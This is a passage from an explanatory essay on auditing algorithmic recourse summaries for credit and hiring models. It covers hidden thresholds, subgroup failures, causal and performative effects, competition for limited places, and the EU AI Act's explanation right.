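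Averaging can also hide a model's threshold. In an example from the RaMiCo paper, three people's outputs change when their ages change from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38, and from 28 to 33. RaMiCo averages these changes into one rule, from about 30 to about 35. The separate changes locate the threshold more precisely. If nothing else about these people matters, it must lie between 32 and 33, because the model gives one output at 32 and the other at 33. An auditor can recover a hidden threshold by changing the feature in small steps and noting where the output changes.

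Short rules can also hide interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a model requires an income of 30 from homeowners and 50 from everyone else. If the summary uses its few conditions on other features and leaves out homeownership, it may tell everyone to raise their income to 50. This works, but it doesn't show that homeowners need only 30. Chatzis and colleagues warn that relying on SOGAR alone could conceal bias in complex relationships between features.

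RaMiCo misses interactions in a different way, because it changes one feature at a time. With model B, applicant 6 has enough income and enough savings, so losing either one alone doesn't lead to a rejection. RaMiCo would find no rule from this applicant's record, although both features matter. Gagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that single changes can oversimplify a model, so RaMiCo combines rules from similar people to explain one person's output. In their test on the census data, the predictions became more accurate as RaMiCo combined more rules.

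An auditor can look for interactions by testing changes separately and then together. Suppose a raise alone works for 10% of a group, paying off debt alone works for 15%, and doing both works for 80%. Then at least 55% of the group need both changes, which the auditor could not have learned from the separate tests.

### Failures concentrated in one group

A rule can have a high success rate overall and still never work for one group of people. Suppose two models have each rejected the same 200 renters, and the rule "raise income to £50,000" has a 90% success rate for both models.

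| Renters | Number | Successes, first model | Successes, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 180 | 162 (90%) | 180 (100%) |
| Self-employed | 20 | 18 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |

The second model might require a guarantor from anyone who is self-employed, but neither the rule nor its overall success rate shows this. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that a summary can hide bias, which applies especially to groups with few records.

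The remedy is to report the rule's success rate separately for each important subgroup, using people whose records weren't used to choose the rule. These rates are still uncertain when a subgroup's sample is small. If the rule fails for all ten self-employed people in a new sample, the true success rate for self-employed people could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails for all 50 in a larger sample, the upper limit is about 6%.

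Descriptive rules can also help an auditor who doesn't know in advance which subgroups to check. The auditor can label each edited record "works" or "fails", fit a small decision tree to half of the records, and test its rules on the other half. For the second model, the tree could produce the rule "if self-employed, fails". The auditor could then search for separate advice for the self-employed.

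## Would the advice work if people followed it?

A program tests a recourse rule by changing entries in a table, but a person who follows the rule has to change something in their life, which may also alter other entries.

The AReS summary for the German credit data has a rule that unmarried women who don't own a house would get a loan if they were married and owned one. To test the rule, the program changes those two entries in each woman's record but leaves her savings and debts as they were. A woman who bought a house would probably spend her savings on the deposit and take out a mortgage, which is itself a large loan. The program never tests a record with those lower savings and higher debts, and the model might reject it.

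Rawal and Lakkaraju acknowledge in one sentence that real-world recourse depends on causal assumptions that may not hold, but AReS does nothing about it.

### When one change causes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera developed the causal objection in *Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (2021). Features affect one another, so a method should work out how an action would change the whole record.

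Suppose a model adds an applicant's income, in thousands of pounds, to three times their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns £42,000 and has been in the job for four years scores 54. The rule for the applicant's subgroup is to earn £6,000 more, but this applicant could get that raise only by changing employers, which would reset their years in the job to zero and lower their score to 48.

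| Situation | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 42 | 4 | 54 | Rejected |
| Record edited by the program | 48 | 4 | 60 | Approved |
| New employer, £6,000 more | 48 | 0 | 48 | Rejected |
| New employer, £18,000 more | 60 | 0 | 60 | Approved |
| Same job for two more years, no raise | 42 | 6 | 60 | Approved |

Following the rule lowers the applicant's score. The raise would have to be three times as large to make up for the lost years, while an applicant who stayed in the same job would need no raise. If 100 rejected applicants had this record and 30 of them could get the raise from their present employer, the summary would show a success rate of 100%, but only those 30 would get a loan. The rule's raise might also be larger than necessary if people used the extra income to pay off debts that the model counts against them.

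König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, define causal recourse. In the notation used earlier for recourse, it means solving

minimise cost(*x*, *a*) subject to P(*f*(*X*ᵖ) = +1 | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*,

where *X*ᵖ is the person's record after the action and *t* is the required probability of success. The term do(*a*) means that the action sets some features and that everything depending on them changes too. For the applicant above, taking the new job at £48,000 leads to the record (48, 0), so causal recourse would not recommend it.

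The difficulty is knowing how the features depend on one another. Predicting an action's effect on one individual requires a full causal model, with an equation for every feature. Predicting its effect on a subpopulation requires only a diagram of which features affect which, but relies on average effects, which are less accurate. The subpopulation approach would suit a recourse summary better, but AReS and SOGAR have no such diagram and change only the feature values that the action names.

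### Does an audit need a causal claim?

The AReS summary illustrates several of the broader objections in *The Hidden Assumptions behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020).

A new feature value may not correspond to any clear action. One AReS rule for foreign workers changes an unskilled job held for a year or less to a skilled job held for at least four years. The worker might get there through a course, a promotion or a new employer, but the rule doesn't specify which. If the skilled job is a new one, the worker will have to wait four years, and the bank may have replaced its model by then. Some changes, such as marriage, would also affect far more than a person's credit record, and few people would make them to improve a credit score. The spread of values in a data set doesn't show how hard one kind of change is compared with another.

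The usual reply is that an auditor wants to learn how the model responds to different inputs, not to advise anyone, and that editing the inputs is the right way to do this. On this view, the marriage rule is useful because the model's output changed when those two entries changed. A bank should want to know whether marital status affected its model's decision, regardless of how marriage affects people's savings.

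This reply works for claims about the model's outputs, but not for claims about effort, which many audits also make. Suppose the model with the threshold of 60 treats men and women identically, but most men can get the £6,000 raise from their current employer and most women have to change jobs. A summary would show the same rule, cost and success rate for both sexes, even though recourse would be much harder for women. An auditor who concluded from the summary that the burden was equal would be making a false causal claim.

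### Learning costs from comparisons

Even if a change has no side effects, someone has to decide how hard it is. Rawal and Lakkaraju argue that experts would struggle to put a precise cost on a feature but can easily judge which of two features is harder to change. For example, it is much harder to increase income than the number of bank accounts. They propose to turn such judgements into costs with the Bradley–Terry model,

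*p*ᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ),

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which experts call feature *i* harder to change than feature *j*, and βᵢ and βⱼ are the two costs. Rearranging the formula gives

βᵢ − βⱼ = ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)).

Here is an invented example with three features:

| Comparison | Share calling the first one harder | Odds | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and bank accounts | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.4 |
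| Owning a house and income | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| Owning a house and bank accounts | 92% | 12 to 1 | 2.5 |

If bank accounts have a cost of 0, income has a cost of 1.4 and a house has a cost of 2.5. The third row follows from the other two because the odds multiply. Real answers rarely fit this well, so the program looks for the costs that fit them most closely.

The comparisons determine only the differences between costs, which is a problem because AReS adds costs together. With the numbers above, opening an account and earning more together cost 1.4, less than the 2.5 for a house. Adding 2 to every cost fits the experts' answers equally well, but the pair of changes then costs 5.4 and the house 4.5, so the house becomes the easier option. The fitting method picks one set of costs using a prior assumption that the experts' answers can't confirm.

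The AReS experiments used random probabilities in place of experts' answers. These probabilities can be circular, with income usually harder than a house, a house harder than a guarantor, and a guarantor harder than income, and no set of costs can reproduce a circular ordering.

Using one difficulty score for everyone also hides differences between people. Suppose half of a group finds an evening course harder than extra shifts, because they look after children in the evening, and the other half finds the shifts harder. Each option is rated harder in half the comparisons, so the model gives them equal scores, even though nobody finds them equally hard. If most of those who look after children are women, a summary that recommends the course will understate how hard it is for women. An auditor could reduce this problem by collecting comparisons from the affected people, separately for each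 group.

### When an institution acts for everyone

An institution that carries out a measure for a whole group can test it on real people first. For example, an employer that plans to send a subgroup on a course can first train a randomly chosen half, wait, and compare how many people in each half the model then approves. The comparison includes any side effects the course has on people's records, and it doesn't require a causal diagram.

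But a trial with a few people can't show what happens when everyone follows the advice. Many people following the same rule can change the data the institution uses to train its next model, and they may also be competing for the same places.

### When the model learns from people who followed the advice

König and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. In past data, good candidates often had a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or be more active on GitHub. Applicants would learn something from the degree, but GitHub activity is easy to fake with tools that post code automatically every day. If many applicants used these tools, activity would no longer indicate skill, and a retrained model would stop relying on it.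 The company would then reject people whom the old model had accepted after they followed the advice.

A degree is a cause of being qualified, while GitHub activity is an effect of it. Causal recourse doesn't solve this problem because it still aims only to change the model's output. A stricter version, improvement-focused causal recourse, recommends the action that takes the least effort among those likely to make the person qualified.

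König and colleagues compared both kinds of causal recourse with counterfactual explanations in simulations, including one based on real data about first-year college grades. They retrained each model on a mix of old records and records of people who had followed the advice. In the college example, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and for causal recourse, but didn't change for improvement-focused recourse. The size of the drop depends on the simulation's design, because the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes. But effects are often easier to change in real life too, and a method that looks for the easiest changes will tend to choose them.

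An auditor can therefore limit a summary's advice to changing features that plausibly make someone a better borrower or employee. That removes the most obvious problem, but advice to change a cause can also fail, as another of their examples shows.

Suppose 800 people apply. Half have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified. Among the rest, everyone with GitHub activity is qualified and no one without it is. The model accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. If 200 of the rejected people then get a degree, which in this example also gives them GitHub activity, only about 18% of them become qualified, because they were the weakest applicants to begin with.

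| People with a degree | Number | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Had one already | 400 | 220 (55%) |
| Got one on the company's advice | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Total | 600 | 256 (43%) |

The model's inputs are now the same for both groups. Fewer than half of these 600 people are qualified, so the retrained model rejects them all, including the 400 who had a degree before anyone gave advice. This example is extreme, and König and colleagues prove that it can't happen under certain assumptions about how unobserved influences work. But an auditor who has only the model and a table of records usually can't check those assumptions.

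### When places are limited

Advice can also fail without any retraining if the institution can accept only a fixed number of people. Suppose ten people apply to a bank that can fund only four loans, and their scores are 90, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 60, 55, 50 and 50. The lowest successful score is 70, so a summary might tell the six rejected applicants to reach 70. Tested against an unchanged threshold of 70, this rule would have a 100% success rate.

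If all six follow it, seven people have a score of 70 and only one loan is left for them. Aiming higher helps, but only up to a point:

| Score that all six reach | Loans they can expect between them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.9 | 14% |
| 76 | 2 | 33% |
| 85 | 3 | 50% |
| 91 | 4 | 67% |

Even if applicants follow the advice, the bank still makes only four loans, so each rejected applicant who succeeds takes a loan from someone who would otherwise have had one. If an institution accepts a share α of applicants, the success rate among those it first rejected can't exceed α/(1 − α), which is 67% for α = 40% and 25% for α = 20%. New applicants reduce the chance of success further. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example with two places, in which one person improves but is rejected again because others improved too and a stronger newcomer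 applied.

Jabbari (2026) simulated this kind of competition in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, using four real data sets and two artificial ones. When everyone who could reach the original threshold did so, barely more of the rejected people got places than if nobody had acted. Advice that allowed for the higher threshold worked much better.

Jabbari also compared one target score for everyone with personal targets. Personal targets achieved the highest acceptance rates, but the common target often took less effort to reach low and moderate rates. In one test on Californian income data, both got about 51% of the rejected people accepted, with a mean effort of 1.11 for personal targets and 0.61 for the common one. A short summary may therefore lose little by using a common target. However, the simulations assume people can change categories by any fraction, so the effort figures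 are only a rough guide.

Two other results matter for group advice:

- **Partial take-up:** On the German credit data, 31% of the rejected people were accepted when everyone followed their advice. When half did, the figure was 21%, about two-thirds of the benefit for half the total effort, because those who acted had fewer competitors.
- **Unequal advice:** One version of the method also chose whom to advise. On the census data, it advised 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women. This raised the acceptance rate by 23 percentage points for rejected men and 11 for rejected women.

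The second result follows from an objective that includes total cost and total successes but not how they are distributed among applicants. None of this applies to a lender that approves everyone below a fixed level of risk, since its threshold doesn't depend on the other applicants.

### What the law requires

Laws on explanation mainly cover individual decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

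The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that covers more than credit decisions. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the text as amended in July 2026, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation relied on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because the General Data Protection Regulation contains an equivalent right.

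It is unclear from the Act's amended dates alone whether a rejected borrower can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, as a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gives the same date for the article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying them. For systems that assess creditworthiness, which Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) describes as high-risk, those rules start on 2 December 2027. In December 2026, an applicant could argue that the right already exists because the Act lists credit scoring by name, and a bank could reply that no such system is legally high-risk until the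 classification rules apply.

Chatzis and colleagues cite Article 86 as an example of a legal requirement to inspect a system's decisions. This overstates the article, which entitles a person to an explanation of a single decision but gives no one a right to an overview of the model.

A lender therefore can't meet either duty by sending every rejected applicant the summary. Suppose a rule about income works for 90% of renters. A renter whom the model rejected because of a recent default may be among the other 10%, and the rule would give them a wrong reason as well as useless advice. An applicant whom no rule covers would get no reason at all. Even a rule that works leaves out what part the model played in the decision and whether staff could have overruled it.

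Neither law requires recourse. A lender can give "income too low" as a specific reason without telling the applicant how much more they would have to earn.
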